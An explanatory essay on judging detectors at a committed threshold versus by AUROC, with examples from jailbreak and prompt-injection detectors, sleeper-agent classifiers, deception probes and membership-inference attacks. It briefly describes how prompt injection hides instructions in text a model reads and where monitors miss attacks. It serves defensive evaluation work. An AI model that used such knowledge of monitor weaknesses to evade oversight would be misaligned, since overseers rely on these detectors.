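# Threshold-free evaluation and fixed operating points: how to judge a detector that must commit to one threshold

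## Scores, thresholds and error curves

A detector is a program that examines a case and gives it a score, a number that is higher the more suspicious the case looks. The case may be a message that tries to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules (a jailbreak), a voice on the telephone, or a photograph of a part on a production line. Before the detector can block the message or reject the part, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers who evaluate detectors can put off that choice by trying every threshold, plotting the errors each would produce, and publishing the whole curve or the area beneath it. But an operator has to set one threshold before the cases arrive, and only the errors at that threshold affect the detector's users.

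A detector can have a high area under the curve and still miss most attacks at a fixed threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. On Llama-2, its area under the curve averaged 0.95 over twelve families of attack, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the same probe, using the same scores, caught 36% of attacks on average.

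### One threshold, two error rates

Every case belongs either to the target class, which the detector is meant to find, or to the harmless class. The true-positive rate (TPR, also called detection rate or recall) is the share of target cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR, or false-alarm rate) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. The pair of rates that one threshold produces on one population is an operating point. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, treats the threshold as the only degree of freedom left in a classifier after training, so fixing it determines every hit and error on a given test set.

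The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, plots TPR against FPR for all thresholds. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing sets off an alarm, to the top right, where everything does. A detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal between them. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) call such curves "threshold-free" measures, unlike "single-threshold" measures such as TPR and FPR.

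In an invented example, a detector's harmless scores and target scores each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for harmless scores and 2.33 for target scores. At a threshold of 1.64, 5% of the harmless scores and 75% of the target scores are above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2.33 lowers the FPR to 1%, but the detector then catches only half of the targets, because 2.33 is the mean of their scores. An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09, which lowers the TPR to 22%. At threshold t, the FPR is 1 − Φ(t) and the TPR is 1 − Φ(t − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

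### What the area measures

The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Hogan and Adams (2023), in *On Averaging ROC Curves*, interpret it in two ways: as the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, and as the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Anyone with labelled data can check the second interpretation by repeatedly drawing one case from each class and counting how often the target case scores higher, a procedure described in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023).

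The area under the curve equals the chance that a random target case outscores a random harmless case. If the threshold is set at the score of one harmless case, the TPR is the chance that a random target case outscores that harmless case. If the harmless case is chosen at random, the FPR is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, because 1% of harmless cases lie in the top 1% of harmless scores, 10% lie in the top 10%, and so on. Averaging the TPR over harmless cases is therefore the same as averaging it along the FPR axis, which gives the area. For the invented detector, the difference between a target score and a harmless score is normal with mean 2.33 and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(2.33/√2), or about 0.95.

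AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as a short proof in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) shows. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores, such as adding a constant or doubling them, doesn't change which score is higher in any pair of one target and one harmless case. The number of pairs in which the target scores higher therefore stays the same, and so does AUROC. The entire ROC curve also stays the same, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes. A measure of the probabilities themselves, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened), does change.

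This is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores come in different units, but hazardous for an operator. Suppose a software update adds 1 to every score of the invented detector while the threshold stays at 2.33. The ROC curve does not change and AUROC is still 0.95, but the FPR rises from 1% to about 9%. *LxCIM* (2025), which itself proposes a rank-based measure, concedes that the results of such measures are hard to match to actual decisions.

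Nor does the area pin down the curve. Sameni derives the limits that one operating point places on AUROC, assuming only that the curve never falls:

TPR × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR)

Applied in reverse, these limits allow a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 to have a TPR anywhere from 0 to 96% at 1% FPR. The invented detector's 50% comes from the shape of its two bell curves, and a different shape with the same AUROC would give a different TPR. The linear probe on Llama-2 caught 71% of attacks at a nominal 5% FPR, close to the bell-curve figure of 75%, but only 36% at 1%, well below the bell-curve figure of 50%. Tehabsim and colleagues also found a far more abrupt change in a detector called MTK, tested on attacks that append a specially built string to the request. With an AUROC of 0.942, MTK caught 11% of these attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. For several such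 pairings of detector and attack, two bell curves of equal width and the same AUROC would have predicted substantially more detection at the chosen threshold, so the invented detector's figures are, if anything, optimistic.

### Precision and the base rate

TPR and FPR each describe one class on its own. The person who has to deal with the alarms meets a mixture, and for that person the important figure is precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of target cases in the traffic. Give the invented detector a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones:

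| Threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms | Detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 75% | 50,000 | 750 | 1.5% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 22% | 1,000 | 220 | 18% |

At the 1% point, about nineteen alarms in every twenty are false, from a detector with an AUROC of 0.95. The general formula, which Sameni obtains from Bayes' rule, is

precision = 1 / (1 + (harmless cases / target cases) × (FPR / TPR))

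Here the ratio of harmless to target cases is 1,000 and FPR/TPR is 0.02, so precision is 1/21, or about 5%. With the same threshold and error rates, precision would be 98% if half of all cases were targets, 85% if one in ten were, 34% if one in a hundred were, and about 0.5% if one in ten thousand were.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He assumed a small installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave traces in ten records each, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its TPR to 70% would reduce precision only to 58%. Letting the FPR rise to 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision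 to around 2%, "by which time no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The same is true of the invented detector. Doubling its TPR to 100% at 1% FPR would raise precision from about 5% to 9%, while cutting its FPR to 0.1% with TPR still at 50% would raise precision to 33%.

Base rates can be this low in chatbot conversations too. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages indicate possible mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. At that base rate, the invented detector would be right about once in 200 alarms at its 1% point. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that, because relevant conversations are so rare, it also runs tests before deployment on examples chosen for their difficulty.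 This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but precision measured on a test set enriched with rare cases does not carry over to ordinary traffic.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR for every threshold, so it depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with a toy classifier that has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Its precision is 60% on ten target and ten harmless cases, but 33% on five target and fifteen harmless cases with the same TPR and FPR. A random detector's precision equals the base rate, so the baseline curve is flat at 0.5 on balanced data and at 0.09 when harmless cases outnumber targets ten to one. The ROC curve does not change with the base rate, provided that the scores within each class keep their distributions. A precision-recall curve is thus closer to what an operator will experience, but only if the test set has the operator's base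 rate.

### Where the threshold comes from

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, states that "Ranking metrics do not choose a threshold". *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, makes the same distinction between estimating the chance of rain, which is a statistical problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella. In the guide's example, an insurer's model flags a case by default when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5. Tuning the threshold to the insurer's own measure of value lowers it to about 0.02, which changes the decisions but leaves the scores and both curves the same.

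Developers should choose the threshold on data reserved for that purpose. They fit the detector on training data, set the threshold on a separate calibration set, and measure the result on test data used in neither step. The scikit-learn guide warns against tuning the threshold on the training data because of overfitting. The model has already been fitted to those cases, so its scores tend to separate the classes more cleanly there than on new cases.

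In the simplest procedure, the operator first sets a false-alarm budget, the highest acceptable FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues score a calibration set of harmless prompts and put the threshold at the matching quantile. With 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, about ten score above the threshold. They then run the detector on separate harmless prompts and count the alarms to get the realised FPR, which may differ from the budget.

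Zhou and Zhan (2026) give a thorough example of data separation in *CrisisFake*, a study of whether detectors can pick out AI-written posts about disasters. They refitted one detector's final layer on posts from 23 disaster events, chose among 312 possible configurations using posts from ten more, and set the thresholds using posts from another nine. The test posts came from a separate dataset covering nine disasters. Splitting by event matters because place names and hashtags recur within a disaster, and a detector could otherwise score better simply because it had seen them before.

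A committed threshold is fixed before anyone scores the evaluation data. An oracle threshold is one that the evaluator picks using the labels of that same data. Reading "TPR at 5% FPR" off a test-set ROC curve uses an oracle threshold, because the test labels determine where on the curve 5% lies. Zhou and Zhan call results at oracle thresholds "descriptive" and results at committed thresholds "prospective". One of their detectors was a Qwen language model used to judge whether a post was AI-written. Its descriptive TPR at 5% FPR was 3.4%. At the committed threshold, it caught 3.6% of AI posts, with a realised FPR of 5.5%. The difference is small, but the descriptive TPR was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

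The gap can be much wider. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers detectors that search a training set for labels an attacker has tampered with. To compare their costs fairly, it sets each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the bad labels, and acknowledges that no defender could do this without already knowing which labels are bad. A fixed rule that needs no such knowledge caught 91.3% in a test with images of trucks and deer, but 67.7% in one with dogs and cats. Results at the 90% threshold were therefore a fair guide to what a defender would get only in the truck and deer test.

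An oracle threshold can also overstate a detector's performance by fitting chance features of the test sample, and it hides poor threshold transfer, which only a committed threshold can reveal. Threshold transfer is how well a threshold set on one population keeps its error rates on another. In *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which identifies ships by the quirks of their radio transmitters, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 20.9% when reused at least ten days later.

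How much of the error curve an evaluation should capture depends partly on what the evaluator knows about the operating conditions. Hogan and Adams point out that error costs and class frequencies often become clear only at deployment, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve, and that the whole curve is redundant once those conditions are known precisely. Much of the literature falls between these two situations, and researchers have settled on three approaches. Advocates of threshold-free evaluation judge the scores over all thresholds, so that nobody can gain by picking a favourable threshold after seeing the test labels. Advocates of a stated false-alarm rate report TPR at a low FPR, because a detector that must rarely trouble harmless users can operate only in that part of the curve. Advocates of cost-based evaluation assign a cost to each kind of error and compare the cost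 at the committed threshold with the minimum cost, at the oracle threshold, so that a badly set threshold counts against the system.

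## The case for threshold-free curves

Most anomaly detectors in the literature come without a rule for setting a threshold, as Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anomaly Detection*. Researchers still need a threshold to report accuracy, and those who use the test labels to set one may do so because the labels are available, not necessarily in bad faith. A curve removes this choice because it includes both good and bad thresholds.

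Fourure and colleagues showed how much a result can change when only the evaluation does. They trained a standard model, a one-class support vector machine, on harmless cases from three public datasets and measured its AUROC and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it needs a threshold. They first set the threshold on the training split. Then they moved the anomalies from the training split into the test set and chose the threshold on the test set so that the number of alarms matched the number of anomalies. Next they cut the test share of the data from 20% to 5%, which removed harmless test cases but kept every anomaly. Finally they searched the test set for the threshold with the highest F1.

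| Evaluation | F1, arrhythmia | F1, network intrusion | F1, thyroid | AUROC, arrhythmia | AUROC, network intrusion | AUROC, thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from training data, 20% split | 0.451 | 0.102 | 0.446 | 0.809 | 0.736 | 0.935 |
| Threshold from test data, 20% split | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.806 | 0.735 | 0.931 |
| Threshold from test data, 5% split | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.735 | 0.929 |
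| Best-F1 threshold, 5% split | 0.888 | 0.971 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.929 |

The final search for the best threshold added only 0.02 or 0.03 to F1. Much of the earlier rise came from the base rate. With the 5% split, anomalies made up about 77% of the arrhythmia test set, so a detector that flagged every case would have had an F1 of 0.87. AUROC hardly changed, because it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, and Fourure and colleagues recommend it as the only measure for comparing anomaly detectors. They also point out that threshold-free measures need no anomalies for setting a threshold, so all of these scarce cases can go into the test set. On the arrhythmia data, this cut the standard deviation of AUROC between runs from 0.065 to 0.020.

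### Selection on noise

A curve removes the gain from fitting a threshold to noise in the test sample, but like an oracle threshold, it hides a shift in the scores.

The noise is easiest to see with a useless detector, whose scores are unrelated to the class. At a threshold fixed in advance, its TPR and FPR are equal on average, so its balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR) averages 0.5. But on a finite test set, its ROC curve wanders above and below the diagonal, and an evaluator who chooses the threshold afterwards will choose the point farthest above it. *Testing the difference between two Kolmogorov-Smirnov values* notes that the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal is equivalent to a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures the greatest distance between two cumulative distributions. The one-sided version applies here because the evaluator only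 wants TPR to exceed FPR.

Smirnov derived the limiting distribution of the one-sided statistic, which *Computing the Cumulative Distribution Function and Quantiles of the One-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Statistic* (2018) reviews. For m target cases and n harmless ones, the probability that the largest gap exceeds x × √(1/m + 1/n) approaches exp(−2x²) as the samples grow. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its tail probability, and the area under exp(−2x²) from zero upwards is √(π/8), or 0.627. For a useless detector, therefore,

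mean of the largest (TPR − FPR) ≈ 0.627 × √(1/m + 1/n)

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. For a useless detector, whose scores are unrelated to the class, balanced accuracy at the best threshold averages about 0.60 with 20 cases in each class, 0.54 with 100, and 0.51 with 1,000. (These figures come from a large-sample formula. Counting every possible ordering of the 40 cases gives 0.59 instead of 0.60.) The same detector's AUROC averages 0.5 at every sample size. AUROC is noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at 20 cases per class, but it falls below 0.5 as often as above. AUROC removes only the bias from choosing a threshold, so publishing only the highest AUROC from ten useless detectors would still bias the result upward.

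Readers can also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distribution to check a published result whose threshold looks suspiciously convenient. Bradley's paper on comparing ROC curves describes using the test to decide whether a classifier's labels are better than random. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 40%, a gap of 0.30. With 20 cases per class, about one useless detector in six would have a gap at least that large at its best threshold, but with 100 per class, fewer than one in 8,000 would. The calculation allows for a threshold chosen after seeing the results, so readers don't need to know how the researchers chose theirs.

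Detectors that work have a milder form of the same bias. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated diagnostic tests for which the investigator picks the cut-off that maximizes the Youden index (TPR − FPR). When the true sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% for each with a sample of 40, and 86% with a sample of 200. The shape of the score distributions made little difference. Smoothing the ROC curve, assuming a particular distribution and leaving out one case at a time all reduced the bias, but less so when their assumptions failed.

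In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found a bias of similar size in real patients. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, treated them as the full population, and drew 1,000 simulated studies from it at each of several sample sizes. Picking the best cut-off within each sample overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and by 1.8 points with 1,000. A cut-off fixed in advance showed no such bias on the same samples, so the bias came from selecting the cut-off rather than from sampling. Specificity stayed within a point of its true value. One participant in ten had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases, which made the sensitivity estimate much noisier than the specificity estimate.

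Such small samples are normal in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression screening, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In three quarters of the studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended their own.

### Shifts that a refitted threshold hides

A larger test set reduces the error from selecting a threshold on noise, but it does not reveal a shift in scores that refitting the threshold has hidden. The software update added 1 to every score of the invented detector, which raised its FPR from 1% to about 9% at the old threshold of 2.33. An evaluator who refits the threshold on fresh test data will move it to 3.33 and report the same 50% TPR at 1% FPR as before. A million test cases would only make that figure more precise.

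*The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) examines oracle thresholds in industrial inspection. It uses MVTec AD, a public benchmark of photographs in fifteen categories, ten of objects such as screws and bottles and five of textures such as leather. Detectors for this task train only on images of faultless products, because a factory has few labelled defects and can't foresee every kind of defect. According to Cools and colleagues, most published methods nonetheless set the threshold using the labels of the test images.

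In their first experiment, they set the threshold using between 10% and 100% of the test set's defects, then counted misses on the full test set. With 10% of the defects, the detector missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. They also withheld whole kinds of defect. The detector missed 28 of 30 defects when they set the threshold without two related kinds of surface damage to tiles, and none when they included them. An ordinary benchmark result corresponds to the most generous of these conditions, in which the evaluator uses every defect in the test set to set the threshold.

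Cools and colleagues write that they fixed each threshold by maximizing AUROC, and they call the general practice "AUROC-based calibration". But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so maximizing it cannot select one. They must have used some further criterion, perhaps a particular point on the ROC curve, and the number of missed defects depends on which criterion they used.

Their comparison of two ways to set the threshold is better evidence of hidden shift. Dinomaly, a leading detector, had an accuracy of 0.98 with a threshold fitted to the labelled test images. Cools and colleagues then set the threshold from normal training images alone, by smoothing the distribution of their scores and taking the 97.5th percentile. Accuracy fell to 0.79. Dinomaly still caught nearly every defect, so the errors were false alarms. The reported accuracy, TPR and F1 together imply that it flagged roughly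 70% of the normal test images, although the percentile allowed for 2.5%. Normal training images had systematically lower scores than normal test images, and the threshold fitted to the test images had compensated for the difference.

Cools and colleagues are promoting their own detector, an extension of Dinomaly whose accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 under the same change. They also tried only one rule for setting thresholds, and Dinomaly might do better than 0.79 with a different one. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and they found it in PatchCore too, an older detector that stores features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance from them. Training images are bound to lie close to their own stored features, so a threshold based on their scores is too low for new images. PatchCore had a near-perfect AUROC on the test set, but it rejected many good products when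 its threshold was set on training images.

Publishing PatchCore's ROC curve would have avoided an accuracy figure that no factory could reproduce, but readers would still not have learned about the false alarms. Curves also don't help with bad labels. Cools and colleagues found obvious defects, including a cracked hazelnut, in test images labelled faultless. They object that an oracle threshold adapts to such mistakes, but AUROC relies on the same labels.

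Some researchers defend oracle thresholds on the ground that every detector gets one. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), who compared twelve detectors in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, recommend giving each model its optimal threshold "for a fair comparison". They were concerned that earlier papers had set thresholds inconsistently, and a common rule does fix that. But oracle thresholds help some detectors more than others. Dinomaly was slightly ahead of the detector that Cools and colleagues built from it when both had oracle thresholds, but 0.16 behind when thresholds were set from normal images.

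### Judging the scores by themselves

Advocates of AUROC have a better argument when nobody intends to act on the alarms. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on the activations of Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter language model, to tell deceptive answers from honest ones, and tested them on other kinds of lie. They wanted to know to what extent the model's internal representations encode a lie, and they made AUROC their main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

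Their results show what a fixed threshold would have hidden. One probe scores an answer by its position along the line between the average activations for honest and deceptive answers. In a test where the model contradicts its own established answers in a harmful context, this probe flagged none of the lies at the default threshold. Its AUROC was 0.62, so the scores carried some information and the threshold was in the wrong place. In another test, where the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task, a logistic probe flagged 1% of the lies. A probe that had found nothing could also produce that figure, but this one had an AUROC of 0.14, far below chance, because it consistently ranked the lies below the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of denial in roughly the opposite direction from a plain fabrication.

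AUROC measures how well one trained probe ranks the cases. It doesn't fully show what information the activations contain, because a poor probe may miss some of it. A new probe, trained on half of the hazardous-task dataset using activations from a follow-up question, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the other half.

Detectors of AI-written text raise a more practical problem, since their scores come in different units. In *SENTRA*, Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their new detector with trained classifiers that output probabilities and with formulas whose scores have no natural cut-off. They had to leave the formulas out when they calculated F1 at a threshold of 0.5, which they call arbitrary, but they could compare all the detectors by AUROC. They describe threshold tuning as "challenging and critical" in practice but "mostly separate" from judging a classifier's quality.

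Much of the disagreement over threshold-free evaluation is about whether a detector's quality can be separated from the choice of threshold. In the inspection results, two detectors that were nearly equal at oracle thresholds performed differently once the thresholds had to come from normal images. This suggests that researchers can't safely assume a competent operator will find a good threshold for any detector. A detector's quality includes how steady its scores are across different sets of harmless cases. The SENTRA evaluation is not designed to measure this steadiness, because Plyler and colleagues calculated AUROC separately within each domain, such as news, recipes or poetry, and then took the average. Human-written recipes could score far higher than human-written news without changing that average, even though a single threshold would then produce very different false-alarm rates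 for the two domains.

Researchers can also report an oracle figure, labelled as such. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, a study of faults in industrial systems such as water-treatment plants, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) divide the faults into easy and difficult ones. They use AUROC to compare results between the two groups, since F1 would change with the number of faults in each. They also report F1 at the best threshold on the test set and label it an oracle figure. It estimates what the scores could achieve with ideal tuning, and it can be a useful diagnostic beside the result at a committed threshold. Advocates of cost-based evaluation use the minimum cost in the same way.

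Their two measures sometimes rank detectors differently. On data from a water-distribution system, the basic version of their detector had a higher AUROC than a standard autoencoder (0.792 against 0.743) but a lower best F1 (0.565 against 0.611). Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the detector with the worse F1, even with perfectly tuned thresholds. AUROC can mislead in other ways, and people can game it, but this discrepancy can occur without gaming.

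Curves are most useful when a company sells one detector to customers as different as a bank and a discussion forum, without knowing their base rates or how they weigh false alarms against missed detections. Alvarez and colleagues prefer threshold-free measures when the share of anomalies is unknown, because the alternative is to guess a threshold. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every FPR, then for any threshold on the weaker detector there is a threshold on the stronger one with the same FPR and more detections. The stronger detector is the better purchase at any base rate and any weighting of the two errors, as long as the customer can find the right threshold. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the customer, who needs to see both curves and will learn little from the areas under them.

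However, a curve doesn't determine which threshold to use. Moustafa and colleagues accept that a working lie detector would need a strict limit on its FPR, because false alarms penalize honest answers, but they leave that problem to future work. Plyler and colleagues had to choose a threshold when they deployed detectors of AI-written text. They tuned it to a target FPR on web pages collected before the release of GPT-2, when people still wrote almost all online text.

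## The case for detection at a stated false-alarm rate

Researchers can also compare detectors at a target false-positive rate (FPR), such as the one Plyler and colleagues set for their deployed text detectors. They measure how many positives each detector catches at the highest FPR its operator will accept, usually 1% or less.

### Certain about a few people

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for using low-FPR measures, already common in computer security, to study machine-learning privacy. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. It works like a detector whose target cases are the training records, or members.

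Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any given user. Both have the same overall accuracy, but A exposes some people with certainty, while B is useless in practice.

AUROC can also rate the two attacks equal. If A is certain only about members, its ROC curve rises to a TPR of 0.1% at zero FPR and then runs straight to the top right corner, so the area under it is 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues give about 51%, which is too high.) B answers only yes or no, with a TPR of 50.05% and an FPR of 49.95%, and its area is also 0.5005. But at an FPR of 0.001%, A identifies about 0.1% of members and B about 0.001%.

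A real attack had the same weakness as B. It guesses that a record is a member if the model's error on it is low. Against a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its balanced accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where its guesses should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest error, so it could show that an image was absent from the training data but not that one was present. At an FPR of 0.1%, it caught no members. An attack by Long and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of only 53.5% but caught 2.2% of members at the same FPR. LiRA, designed by Carlini and colleagues, caught 8.4%. It trains many similar models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group's outputs on that record are more like the real model's.

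### The move into alignment

*PSA*, a forum post by someone with a background in privacy research, brought the argument to AI alignment. It discussed a blog post in which Anthropic tested classifiers for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when they meet a particular trigger. The AUROCs were all between about 97% and 99%, too close together to distinguish the classifiers, and Anthropic's graphs zoomed in on FPRs below 5% to show the differences. *PSA* asked alignment researchers to go further by reporting TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes. A reply to the post provided both for the Anthropic classifiers.

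The post's author argues that rare events matter a great deal in both privacy and alignment. But the analogy is limited, because an attacker needs to expose only a few people, while a company that monitors its models for deception wants to catch most of the rare cases. A monitor with Attack A's abilities would miss nearly all of those cases.

Defenders have a better reason to care about low FPRs, which *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) explains for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a language model will read. If a model provider screens all its traffic, most of the input is ordinary chat, which almost never contains an injection, so even a small FPR blocks many innocent users. Meta's detector PromptGuard flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold, a rate that Jacob and colleagues doubt any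 provider would accept. PromptGuard had the highest AUROC of the existing detectors they tested, 0.874, but caught only 12.8% of injections at 1% FPR. InjecGuard, with an AUROC of 0.765, caught 20.4% at the same FPR.

### Logarithmic axes and partial areas

On an ordinary ROC plot, FPRs below 1% take up a hundredth of the width. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so on a plot that runs from 0.01% to 100%, FPRs below 1% take up half. Researchers usually make both axes logarithmic, which keeps a random detector on the diagonal. Zero has no logarithm, so *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026), which includes a membership inference test, omits points where either rate is zero. The area under a curve drawn on logarithmic axes is not the AUROC.

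Partial AUC is the area under the ordinary ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Researchers scale it in two ways:

average TPR = area / limit

McClish scaling = ½ × (1 + (area − limit²/2) / (limit − limit²/2))

In the second formula, limit²/2 is the area for a random detector and limit is the area for a perfect one, so random detectors score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. For the invented detector, with two bell curves 2.33 apart, the area up to 1% FPR is about 0.0038, which gives 0.38 on the first scale and 0.69 on the second. A reader who doesn't know which scale the researcher used can't interpret either number. *Readout and Operating-Point Sensitivity in Event-Stream Candidate Selection* (2026) uses the first scale with a limit of 20%, where a random detector scores 0.1. *CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, uses the second with a limit of 2%.

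Partial AUC averages over a range of false-alarm rates, so it depends less than a single TPR on the scores of one or two harmless examples. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer membership inference attack, reports partial AUC alongside TPR at low FPR for this reason. The evaluator still has to choose the limit of the range, and if two detectors' ROC curves cross, that choice can change which one scores higher.

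### Two studies of prompt-injection detectors

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections. They tested them on held-out prompts from the same collections and on three sets from elsewhere. One of these sets pairs 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words such as "ignore" or "system". The detectors included a simple word-frequency model, two fine-tuned language models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa), and a combination of RoBERTa with hand-written rules for signs of an attack, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. These are average results on the set with attack-like harmless prompts, over three random splits of the training collections:

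| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| RoBERTa | 0.834 | 11% | 35% | 57% |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.762 | 28% | 44% | 53% |

The word-frequency model has the highest AUROC, but DeBERTa catches more injections at FPRs of 1% and 5%. Adding the rules to RoBERTa lowered its AUROC by 0.07 and more than doubled its TPR at 1% FPR.

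DeBERTa's lead at 1% FPR is uncertain because the standard deviation of its TPR between splits was 19 percentage points, more than its 12-point lead over the word-frequency model. The gain from the rules is somewhat more certain, at 17 points with standard deviations of 11 and 4. An FPR of 1% also amounts to only three of the 339 harmless prompts. DeBERTa came first on both measures on the held-out prompts from the training collections, so the two measures don't always disagree.

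Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector. At 5% FPR, it caught 33% of injections in a conventional test set but 0.3% in the set with attack-like harmless prompts. A TPR at a stated FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases the researchers used.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts and tested them on ordinary prompts and on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Of these hard prompts, 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for topics such as security and system prompts, and the researchers wrote the other 600. On ordinary prompts, their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 98.4% of attacks at 1% FPR. With the threshold at 0.5, it flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of the hard prompts from public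 collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote.

To test whether a better threshold would help, Shire and Kim trained each detector five times and tried thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the hard public prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for a word-frequency model and 28% for DistilBERT, a smaller language model.

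These are oracle results, because the search used the labels of the test data. Oracle thresholds usually make a detector look better than it is, which strengthens the negative finding here. If the best threshold in hindsight misses the target, any threshold chosen in advance will also miss it on the same data. The problem is then how the detector ranks prompts, since too many harmless ones score higher than too many attacks. Only changing the scores can fix this, and retraining helped only partly. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with attack-like language to the training data, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test but stayed at 31% on the public ones.

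The argument requires a search that covers every useful threshold, and there is some doubt that this one did. In a second search, Shire and Kim chose thresholds using all 1,472 hard prompts, which gives an oracle frontier, the best trade-off between false alarms on those prompts and attacks caught. They excluded thresholds that caught fewer than half of the attacks. They report that DeBERTa's lowest FPR on the hard prompts was 15.5%, which conflicts with their report that it could reach 10% while catching as many as 92.2% of attacks. The second result would also allow an F1 above 0.95, which they had found impossible at that FPR in the first search.

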